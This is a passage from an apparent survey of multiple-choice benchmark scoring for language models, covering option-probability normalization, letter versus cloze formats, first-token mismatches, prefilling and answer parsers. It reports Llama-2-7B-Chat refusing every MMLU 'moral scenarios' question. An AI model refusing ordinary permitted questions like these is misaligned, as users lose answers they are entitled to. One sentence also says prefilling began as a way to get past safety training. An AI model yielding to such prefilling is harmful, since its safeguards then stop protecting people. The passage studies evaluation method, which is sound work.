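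If competition from unlisted wordings were the main problem, moving probability onto the listed options should raise accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested this with six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They added up the probabilities of all the listed options. Call this total $M$, so that $1-M$ is the probability of everything else the model could write. Competition cannot have changed the answer if

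$$1 - M < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{runner-up}).$$

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other texts. Even if all of those texts were other words for a puddle, their probabilities and that of "puddle" would add up to only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55.

When the options had letters, listing them in the prompt and adding one worked example raised $M$ to nearly 100% for all six models. With the options and two examples in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models.

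Accuracy did not always rise with $M$. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT-30B, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which was also when $M was lowest. On MMLU, the rank correlation between $M$ and accuracy across prompts was −0.84 for both models. For the instruction-tuned models FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, it was 1.00 and 0.98. For the original GPT-3 davinci, accuracy hardly changed while $M$ rose substantially.

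A further experiment shows how $M$ and accuracy can change by different amounts. Showing models the MMLU options without the question raised $M$ from 0% to about 67% on average. Adding the question raised $M$ by only another 3 percentage points but improved accuracy by about 12. Models can see from the list which texts are admissible, and this can raise the probability of right and wrong options alike, whereas the score depends only on which option has the highest probability.

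In these results, PMI always helped when the prompt left out the options, but it usually lowered the strongest models' accuracy when the prompt listed them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that PMI penalizes an option that answers many questions, because that option has a high probability even without a specific question. They note that the GPT-3 paper found a version of PMI helpful on only 5 of 17 datasets.

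They advise evaluators to leave the options out of the prompt and normalize the probabilities for base models, but to list lettered options and skip normalization for instruction-tuned models. They based this advice on models from 2020 to 2022, and no two of those models differed only in instruction tuning. The advice no longer holds for all base models, because Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that strong ones such as Llama-3-70B do much better with lettered options.

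### Why letters are difficult for some models

Letter scoring requires the model to match its answer to a letter, which option-text scoring does not. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt asks what colour corn is and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as A to D. The model has to work out that corn is yellow, find "yellow" in the list and produce the letter beside it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this skill symbol binding and gives an example in which GPT-3 failed at it. When the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability, which meant pizza. After pizza and French beans swapped places, it still chose "A", which now meant French beans.

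To compare models, researchers presented 100 OpenBookQA questions in all 24 possible orders of their four options. For each question, they measured how often the model chose its most frequent answer, matching answers by content rather than letter. A model that always chooses "A" scores 25%, and one that always chooses the same content scores 100%, even if that answer is wrong. GPT-2 and the smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 25%. Codex and the larger InstructGPT model were by far the most consistent. OpenAI had trained both further from GPT-3, Codex on code and InstructGPT on following instructions. GPT-3 itself was about half as consistent as those two models.

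The accuracies on OpenBookQA, with five worked examples, show what this does to a score:

| Model | Raw sum | Mean per token | PMI | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0% | 46.8% | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 41.8% | 49.6% | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 43.0% | 51.4% | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT are one point apart under PMI and 36 points apart under letter scoring. Switching from PMI to letter scoring lowers GPT-3's score by 16 points and raises InstructGPT's by 19. Instruction tuning probably taught the model to use the list of options, rather than that much elementary science.

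When a model that can bind letters to options is scored on letters, it can compare the options with each other, and their wording no longer distorts the probabilities. Robinson and colleagues demonstrated this by randomly changing the case of the characters in each option or by inserting stray spaces. Codex's option-text scores fell by an average of 12.4 and 10.3 percentage points, respectively, but its letter scores fell by only 1.3 and 0.5. Scoring letters also takes only one run per question, while a question with $n$ options takes $n$ runs for option texts and $2n$ for PMI.

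Robinson and colleagues found that scoring letters beat scoring option texts on 16 of 20 datasets, by 9.7 points on average with worked examples, even though they let option-text scoring use whichever normalization did best on the test questions. Three of the four exceptions tend to have very short answers, often a single word, so length and phrasing matter less. The fourth, PIQA, has questions that read much like sentences to complete.

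If a model cannot bind letters to options, its letter probabilities don't measure its knowledge. They reflect biases instead, such as a general preference for "A". If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, such a model scores close to chance regardless of its knowledge. Option-text scoring can detect some of that knowledge much earlier, because it relies only on predicting text, which the model was trained to do. But a score above chance doesn't prove knowledge, since GPT-3 scored 43.5% on HellaSwag without being given the question.

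### The OLMES rule

Gu and colleagues observed the change within a single model by testing OLMo-7B-0424, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU's validation questions at successive points in training. Early on, letter scoring gave chance-level results, while cloze scoring, which compares option texts without listing them in the prompt, was already informative. After about 400 billion training tokens, letter scores began to rise above chance. Late in training, they were far better, and cloze scores had levelled off.

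They found a similar divide between finished models. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest 8 of their 15 base models scored near chance with letters but above it with cloze scoring. Among the stronger models, Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze scoring, so its error rate was almost five times as high without the list of options.

OLMES therefore runs each model in both formats on every benchmark and reports the better score. It also fixes the normalization for the cloze format after comparing four versions on the 15 models:

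| Normalization | Benchmarks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA | Options often contain unusual words |
| Per character | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa | Best or nearly best scores, at lower cost than PMI |
| None | BoolQ, WinoGrande | Answers are "yes" or "no", or the scored text is identical for both options |

The results agree with Holtzman and colleagues' on two points: PMI was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, and dividing by characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, PMI won by 8 models to 7, but OLMES divides by characters because PMI requires extra computation. The method OLMES prescribes stayed close to the best one for each model, and the largest gap, on BoolQ, was 1.1 percentage points.

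Reporting the better format gives weak models a usable score without understating strong ones, but it also puts two kinds of score in the same column. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B's 54.2% comes from cloze scoring and Llama-2-13B's 67.3% from letters. The mixture does little harm here, because Meta's own letter scores were very similar, at 53.7% and 67.6%. But Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used cloze scoring for both, had them only 6.3 points apart instead of about 13. So the OLMES figure for a model that has just learned to bind letters to answers reflects this new skill as well as its knowledge of science. Taking the higher of two scores also raises the result slightly by chance, mostly when the two are close.

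### Log-probability scoring in 2026

Researchers still use these rules for models whose probabilities they can read, especially when they want to test a change to the model itself. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, scores ARC and OpenBookQA by the mean log-probability per token and breaks ties by the raw sum. It also examines calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match its actual accuracy. Measuring calibration requires the options' probabilities, not just a chosen letter, and those probabilities depend on the normalization. In the example about the Sun, rescaling the three options' probabilities to add up to 1 gives "Fire" 83% under the raw sum, while using the per-token means gives the coal option 50%. The same model would therefore seem confident under the raw sum but uncertain under the mean.

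*Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) applies the EleutherAI harness to models that produce many tokens at once. It hides all the answer's tokens, runs the model once and reads the probability of each token at its position. The model predicts each token without using the earlier ones in the answer, whereas the formula for $S_i$ conditions on them. Its log-probability score is therefore not quite the same quantity as an ordinary language model's, even though both come from the same harness.

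Some researchers also tune the scoring rule. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) mixes the ordinary per-token score with PMI and searches for the best weights for each language and task. It then uses the weights found for its own models on two comparison models. This keeps the formula the same across models, but may favor the models the weights were chosen for.

Reporting results under several scoring rules is safer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examines models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. It scores each model by the sum, the mean and PMI without listing the options, and by letters with the options listed in their original and reversed order. Readers can then check whether an apparent effect of lower precision persists when the scoring rule changes.

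### Open and closed models in one table

An evaluator who wants to include closed models with hidden probabilities has to read their written answers instead. Raimondi and colleagues did this for their 1,500 mathematics questions, each with three options. They scored five open models by the mean log-probability of the option texts. They told three closed models to reply with only 0, 1 or 2 inside a pair of tags, and marked any reply in another format as wrong. All eight models appear in a single table:

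| Model | Access | What the harness read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Written label | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | Written label | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Open | Option log-probabilities | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Open | Option log-probabilities | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | Written label | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Open | Option log-probabilities | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Open | Option log-probabilities | 81.5% |
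| Llama-3.1 8B | Open | Option log-probabilities | 70.4% |

They conclude that closed models are still ahead but specialized open models are catching up quickly. The best closed model leads the best open one by 1.5 percentage points, or about 23 questions. That gap is far too small to tell whether it comes from the models or the protocols. Llama-3-70B's score on ARC-Challenge moved by almost 25 points when only the format changed.

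It isn't clear whether mixing the scoring methods favours the closed or the open models. The closed models saw all three options and could rule out the implausible ones, and a model such as GPT-5 can work through a problem before it writes its label. A model scored by log-probability straight after the prompt can't do that working. But a closed model could lose a point for leaving out a tag, while an open model had a one-in-three chance of a point even when it didn't know the answer.

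Raimondi and colleagues argue that log-probabilities avoid parsing errors, give the same result every time and reduce the influence of option order. Log-probabilities do avoid parsing errors. Their results are also largely repeatable, although Gu and colleagues warn that the batch size or the graphics processor can change an answer when two options are very close. Whether they reduce the influence of order depends on the prompt. Leaving out the list of options removes the effect of order, but comparing probabilities alone doesn't, since GPT-3 still persistently chose "A".

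It is also unclear which rule produced the open models' scores. Raimondi and colleagues give a formula that divides by the number of tokens, but they say they used the EleutherAI harness, whose built-in normalized accuracy divides by the number of characters, according to Gu and colleagues. Unless Raimondi and colleagues added their own metric, the published formula did not produce the scores in the table, and the two rules can pick different answers.

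Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, handle the problem more carefully. They used letter scoring for 22 open models and put the models tested through an interface, which were scored on their final answers, in a separate table. Their main comparisons also keep the scoring rule the same, because they test each model on the same question and correct answer before and after replacing the wrong options with more famous names. The scoring rule still differs between the two groups of models. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, the correlation between being correct and choosing a famous name averaged −0.86 for the open models on one dataset. It ranged from −0.41 to −0.65 for the models tested through an interface. Abdallah and colleagues interpret this as a weaker bias in the stronger models, but the change in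 scoring could account for some of the difference.

Evaluators can avoid most of this uncertainty by having the open model write its answers too. If Raimondi and colleagues had also given Qwen3-Coder the prompt they used for Claude, they could have compared the two models on written labels and reported the log-probability score separately.

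## Does the likeliest first token match the answer the model writes?

Letter scoring records an option letter even when a chat model would begin its response with "The", "Sure" or an apology. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.97 as the first token, the harness still picks the most likely of the four letters, which together have a probability of at most 0.03.

### Why evaluators read the first token

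The practice is older than chatbots. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers fine-tuned BERT and similar models with a separate output layer for each task, and this layer could assign probabilities only to the available options. T5, which produces text, learned to give an option label as its next word because its training included many tasks in that format. Base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly to write answers that evaluators could interpret, so it was more practical to rank the option letters by probability.

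An instruction-tuned model writes a usable answer, but that answer can disagree with the ranking of option letters by first-token probability. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. In misalignment, the most probable first token isn't an option letter. In misinterpretation, it is a letter that doesn't stand for a choice, like the first word of "A possible answer could be C". Under greedy decoding, the written answer and the ranking can hardly differ in any other way, because a model whose most probable first token is a letter will write that letter.

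Some researchers still score instruction-tuned models by the first token alone. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), for example, tests small models this way and counts whichever of A to D is most likely as the first token as the model's answer. This keeps the test conditions comparable, but it doesn't show how often the model would have started with something else.

### How often the two readings disagree

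*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024; not the MMLU-Pro team) measured the disagreement between the likeliest first token and the written answer. The team tested six instruction-tuned models on MMLU and on 414 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They presented each question ten times with the options in different orders. Survey questions have no correct answers, so OpinionQA shows only whether the first token and the written answer agree.

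They also varied how firmly they asked the model for a letter. The loosest instruction was to select one of the listed options. A firmer one added "only give a single letter", and the firmest was to start the answer with a single letter. A fourth version kept the loose wording but added a dummy example ending in "Answer: C".

They first classified the written answers by searching for a letter followed by a full stop, but this was right for only 55% of the OpinionQA test responses. They then labelled 2,070 responses by hand and fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on some of them. This classifier was 99% accurate on responses not used in training, so its errors can't account for much of a mismatch as large as 50%. For MMLU, they used a similar classifier from *Look at the Text*.

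These are the MMLU results with the "only give a single letter" instruction and no worked examples:

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, letter scoring | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
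| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Comparing accuracies misses most of the disagreement. Llama-2-7B-Chat's most likely first token and its written answer differ on half the questions, but their accuracies are only 6 points apart. The gap is small because in many of the mismatches, either both answers are wrong or a question only the first token gets right is offset by one only the written answer gets right.

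On OpinionQA, the mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Firmer instructions reduced it for five of the six models. The dummy example led to more mismatches than the firmest instruction for five of the six, apparently because the models copied its letter. Under letter scoring, Llama-2-70B-Chat chose C about 85% of the time with the example, compared with 32% under the firmest instruction, while its written answers were spread more evenly. When Wang and colleagues changed the example's ending to "Answer: A/B/C", the choices shifted towards A and B.

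### Refusals

Many of the mismatches on OpinionQA involved refusals, but a considerable share did not. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 51.4% of the questions, either by choosing an option labelled "Refused" or by declining in prose. Earlier work on the same survey questions had reported low refusal rates. The larger Llama 2 models refused less often than the 7B model.

Refusals also affected MMLU, where they are harder to justify. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all 895 questions in the "moral scenarios" subject, about 6% of the test set. Its written answers therefore scored zero on that subject, while letter scoring still recorded a letter for every question and gave credit when it was correct. The letters may reveal some knowledge that the refusals hide, so the better score depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure what the model knows or what a user would receive.

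### Which reading is more stable?

The follow-up, *Look at the Text*, tested whether the first-token answer or the written answer changes less when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. It covered four models on MMLU, including Gemma-7B-Instruct, which had the highest mismatch rate at 56.8%. Wang and colleagues introduced typos, scrambled the letters inside words, swapped words within the question, reordered the options, and added three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know").

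They measured the entropy of the answers over repeated runs for all but the added options. Entropy is 0 if the answer is always the same, 1 if the answers split evenly between two options, and 2 if they split evenly among four.

| Model | Typos: letter scoring | Typos: written answer | Reordering: letter scoring | Reordering: written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
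| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were more stable than letter-scored answers for every model except Mistral, whose two sets of answers agreed on 90% of questions. Adding the three options changed up to nearly 70% of the Gemma and Llama models' letter-scored answers, far more than it changed their written answers. For Mistral, it changed about a quarter of the answers under either scoring method. The accuracy gap between the two methods also grew with the mismatch rate. Gemma scored 30.2% on letters and 50.8% on written answers.

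Some of the instability came from scoring the wrong token. Llama 2 always started its response with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried scoring the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. Letter scoring became slightly more stable but remained less stable than the written answers.

Refusals probably make the written answers look better on these measures than they should, because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent. Llama-2-7B-Chat's written answers showed no selection bias on "moral scenarios" only because it never chose a letter. The written accuracies are also inexact. The two papers agree on Llama-2-7B-Chat's letter score of 34.9%, but they give 41.0% and 43.1% for its written answers.

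### Newer models

These mismatch rates describe models from 2023 and early 2024. Newer tuned models can favor one opening even more strongly. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that the most probable first meaningful token in responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a mean probability of 99.5% for the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B and 97.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. Such responses typically open with "First", "Let" or "To".

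Kim and No also had the models complete answers that began with less likely tokens. The tuned Gemma model was correct 96.7% of the time when it started with its most probable first token and 96.6% when it started with its twentieth most probable. The base version had a flatter first-token distribution, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. So although the tuned model gave one first token a much higher probability than the others, starting with a different one had almost no effect on its accuracy. They found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the first-token distribution even more concentrated.

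*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports similar evidence from open-ended factual questions. When a model began its answer with a wrong token despite giving substantial probability to a correct one, the wrong token's probability rose with model size in instruction-tuned models but stayed near 0.30 in base models.

None of these questions had lettered options, so the figures are not mismatch rates. If the prompt leads a tuned model to answer with a letter, the probability may be similarly concentrated on that letter. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 base and tuned models, mostly from 2024, with a prompt that included "Answer with a single letter only" and a response that already began with "Answer:". For 11 of the 13 models, the most probable letter matched the written one in at least 98.5% of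 cases. The other two were base models that sometimes wrote no letter. Because the written answers also followed "Answer:", we can't infer from this result how often letter scoring matches the response to an ordinary chat prompt.

Log-probability scoring and generated answers can still give very different results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared the two on RedSage-Bench. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% on generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively. Wang and colleagues had found that letter scoring underestimates tuned models, but Gemma-4 scored higher by log-probability. Some of that gap could come from how the harness reads the generated text.

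### Supplying the start of the answer

If a model starts its response with something other than a letter, the evaluator can prefill the response, which means writing its first words. The harness puts a phrase such as "The correct option is:" after the marker that opens the model's turn, then reads the probability of each option letter as the next token. Prefilling began as a way to get past a model's safety training by making the response start with agreement.

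Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 benchmarks, using the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 points for Ministral-8B and 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Their results include some losses, the largest from 77.5% to 64.3% for Gemma-7B on a test of moral decisions, although they describe the gains as consistent across all datasets. Telling the model in the prompt to answer only with an option was less reliable overall, but it produced most of the improvement on MMLU for Gemma-2-9B, which went from 33.9% to 70.2% with the instruction and to 72.1% with prefilling.

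For four of the models, they also report how often the likeliest token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. On MMLU:

| Model | Letter comes first: no prefill | Letter comes first: prefill | Letter-scoring accuracy: no prefill | Letter-scoring accuracy: prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
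| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Prefilling also improved calibration in most of their comparisons. But it doesn't always produce a letter, as Phi-4 shows. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) asked models to pick a number and found a more extreme failure. With a prefilled start, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned a probability of less than 1 in 10,000 to a valid bare number.

The main objection to prefilling is that it tests a response the user would never see. Llama-2-7B-Chat would probably have produced letters for "moral scenarios" if the harness had started its answers, and its refusals would have disappeared from the results. A reasoning model would also lose its working if the supplied phrase replaced the reasoning trace. Cappelletti and colleagues treat freely written answers as the gold standard, but count it as a success that prefilling sometimes scores higher. A method that scores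 higher than the written answers may test knowledge better, but it describes the chatbot's behavior less accurately because it doesn't reproduce those answers.

### When the first token is still worth reading

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) defends letter scoring by arguing that the letters' relative probabilities are meaningful in a reasonably competent model, even if those probabilities are small and the model would have written filler first. Results for Llama-3.1-8B support this. The model's likeliest first token was a letter on fewer than one in ten MMLU questions, but ranking the letters still gave a score of 63.1%, only 5 points below the prefilled score. Gemma-7B's 20-point gap in *Look at the Text* is evidence against relying on letter scoring.

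Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in *Scoring the Wrong Question*. They quoted a multiple-choice question in a prompt, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked the model how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1 because it began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, but rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 still produced what looked like an ordinary forecast.

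Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted the reader's success no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. (AUC is the probability that a correct case gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.) Supplying the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. In a separate test, the same models judged whether a proposed answer was true. They again gave "True" and "False" almost no probability, but comparing the two probabilities gave an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A low total probability is therefore a reason to compare the ranking with the correct answers, which is the only way to tell whether the ranking is useful.

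Guo and colleagues advise evaluators to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers, look at the most likely token overall, and read what the model writes from that position. Evaluators should also check that the permitted answers begin with different tokens, and repeat these checks after supplying the start of the model's answer. The result also depends on which tokens count as each letter. If "B" has a probability of 0.30 and "A" has 0.25, B scores higher, but adding 0.10 for "a" and 0.02 for "b" puts A ahead, 0.35 to 0.32. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) combines the versions of each letter with and without a leading space, but for some models this still misses tokens such as "(B".

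Reading the first token is still easiest to justify for base models, because they usually write no chat response that it could misrepresent. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) still scores them by log-probability, partly because probabilities can reveal gradual progress early in training. Base models' letter probabilities may also be better calibrated. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that, with the same plain prompt, two instruction-tuned Gemma models were overconfident by 15 and 23 points, while the base versions' confidence was within 2 points of their accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite pattern, with a gap between confidence and accuracy of 10.2 points for the base model and 0.8 for the tuned one. Base models can also be more sensitive to the prompt's last character. In early experiments for *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*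 (2026), a space after the final colon often made several base models stop without answering, while the tuned versions handled it.

For a tuned model, letter scoring is reasonable if the evaluator wants to measure knowledge and has checked the letter scores against a sample of written answers. It is a poor choice for opinion surveys and safety tests, where a refusal is part of the result. Adding a "Refused" option doesn't solve this, because the models in *My Answer is C* had one and still sometimes declined in prose.

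## How much of a score depends on the program that reads written answers?

If the evaluator lets a tuned model write its answer, the first token no longer decides the result, but a part of the harness called the parser has to find the model's choice in the text. When the parser misses a correct answer or picks out the wrong letter, the accuracy drops as if the model had got the question wrong. A reader who sees only the accuracy cannot tell the parser's errors from the model's.

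### A typical parser

A parser usually tries several rules in order, moving to the next only if the previous one finds nothing. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026), a paper on bias in multiple-choice tests, lists the patterns in MMLU-Pro's evaluation code. The prompt tells the model to finish with "the answer is" and a letter, so the code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, with or without brackets. If that fails, it looks for "Answer:" and a letter. If that fails too, it takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the response, and if there is none, it guesses.

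Suppose the correct answer to a physics question is F, and a model writes, "At first sight the answer is (C), but that ignores friction. Answer: F, though I would check the units."

| Rule | What the parser looks for | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed phrase | "answer is" and a letter | C |
| Looser phrase | "Answer:" and a letter | F |
| Last letter | The last capital from A to J standing alone | I |
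| Instructed phrase, at the end only | "the answer is" and a letter as the final words | None |

A person would read the answer as F. Applying the rules in MMLU-Pro's order gives C, because the first rule finds a match and the parser never tries the second. The last-letter rule matches the pronoun "I" as option I, one of the test's ten options. On a four-option test, the article "A" can cause the same error.

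Trying "Answer:" first would fix this response, but the parser would then misread others. The loose rules also recover answers that a stricter parser would miss. If a response ends with "The answer is" and the letter in bold, the two asterisks before the letter prevent the first rule from matching, but the last-letter rule still finds the right answer.

### The arithmetic of unread responses

Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, $u$ the share of responses that the parser can't read, and $g$ the chance that an unread response gets credit anyway. If the parser reads all the other responses correctly, and if its failures have nothing to do with whether the answer was right, then

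$$\text{score} = (1-u)\,a + u\,g.$$

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on a ten-option test, but the harness can't read 25% of its responses. If unread responses count as wrong, $g=0$ and the model scores 60%. If the harness picks an option at random for each unread response, $g=0.1$ and the model scores 62.5%. A second model with a true accuracy of 65% would score higher under either rule if the harness could read all its responses.

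Parsing failures lower a model's score by $u(a-g)$, where $u$ is the share of responses the parser can't read, $a$ is the model's accuracy, and $g$ is the chance that the harness guesses correctly in its place. With the same share of unread responses, a strong model therefore loses more than a weak one. A model that is right only 10% of the time loses nothing if the harness guesses at random among ten options. Parsing failures can thus make models look closer in ability than they are.

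Guessing also adds some random variation between runs, unless the harness fixes the random seed. If the program can't read a quarter of the responses, guessing again would typically move the score by about 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro and about 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond, which has far fewer questions.

An evaluator could also leave unread responses out of the calculation. In the first example, this would recover the true 80%, but only because the failures were independent of correctness. Hard questions tend to produce longer and messier responses, so the unread ones probably include more wrong answers. Suppose that the model is right on 90% of the responses that the parser can read and on 50% of those it can't. Its true accuracy is again 80%:

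| Treatment of unread responses | Failures independent of correctness | Failures mostly on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 60% | 67.5% |
| Guess among ten options | 62.5% | 70% |
| Leave out | 80% | 90% |

Leaving out unreadable responses now overstates the accuracy by 10 points, and it would reward a model for writing such responses to questions that are difficult for it.

### How often do parsers fail?

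The best published rates for MMLU-Pro come from Nowak and colleagues, who tested 13 open models with up to about 30 billion weights. They asked the models to finish with the full text of the chosen option instead of its letter, so their rates measure how often models use an instructed phrase, not how often MMLU-Pro's own parser fails. They kept the first two rules and adapted the others. The third looks for an option's wording anywhere in the response, and the fourth takes the last sentence. A small model then picks the option most similar to the extracted text.

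| Model | "answer is" | "Answer:" | Wording of an option | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.8% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

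The first rule was enough to read more than 95% of responses from each of the ten models other than the two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-20b. Nowak and colleagues checked the DeepSeek responses by hand and found mainly formatting faults, such as missing spaces. A parser with only the first rule would have lost 27% of the first model's responses but less than 1% of Gemma's.

The later rules extracted something from almost every response, but not necessarily the answer the model chose. For one DeepSeek response in six, the parser had to rely on the last sentence, which may not have stated a choice. The same model scored 35.3% on MMLU-Pro in the ordinary letter format, while Qwen3-8B, which shares its base model, scored 63.8%. Parsing errors could explain part of the gap, but the two models also had different further training, and the results don't separate these causes.

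Telling the model to use a set phrase is also less reliable when it may answer in another language. Nowak and colleagues note that a proper multilingual test would need extraction rules for each language. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model to put its letter inside a pair of answer tags, which look the same in any language. Their benchmark, *INCLUDE-2.0*, has four-option questions in 91 languages. Their strict rule accepts only a well-formed pair of tags with a single letter between them.

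They began with the strict rule alone, but added a lenient one after examining how the models responded. The lenient rule first tries the strict one, then accepts a letter with other text inside the tags, a bare letter without tags, a letter followed by punctuation and text, and finally an explicit "answer is" phrase. A model that puts "B. iron" between the tags scores zero under the strict rule but can get credit under the lenient one. Under either rule, a response that doesn't fit scores zero and is not assigned a guessed answer.

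Since the lenient version changes only responses that would otherwise get nothing, it can't lower a score, though it may give some undeserved credit. A loose rule that runs ahead of a better one can do much more damage. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on how the software around a model affects its results, shows this with Qwen3-8B's responses to the 1,319 mathematics problems in GSM8K's test set. Verma generated the responses once, saved them and scored the identical text with three extraction rules:

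| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule scored almost 36 points below the simplest one because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working, even though it looks the most thorough. The strict rule credited 33 fewer correct answers than the last-number rule, in some cases because the model kept writing after the marker.

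GSM8K's answers are numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much the choice of parser could change a multiple-choice score. The effect is probably smaller for letters, because a worked solution contains many numbers that a parser could mistake for the answer. But a response that discusses options A to J in turn also contains many wrong letters that a parser could pick up.

### Pattern matching and model judges

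A second language model can read the response instead, and it should handle unexpected wording better. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), on a model for European languages, compares the two methods with human readings. The EuroLLM team gave 100 questions from each of four benchmarks to Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, and asked them to use the phrase "the answer is X". A human annotator then judged whether each of the 1,200 responses matched the correct answer.

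For the automatic readings, the team used an existing set of patterns and three large models as judges. Each judge saw the question, the response and the correct answer, and had to say whether the response meant the same as the correct answer. The team averaged the three verdicts. These are the accuracies on the three benchmarks with lettered options:

| Benchmark | Model | Patterns | Model judges | Human |
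|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| MMLU | Qwen-3-32B | 79.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.3-70B | 56.0% | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3-32B | 59.0% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma-3-27B | 59.0% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
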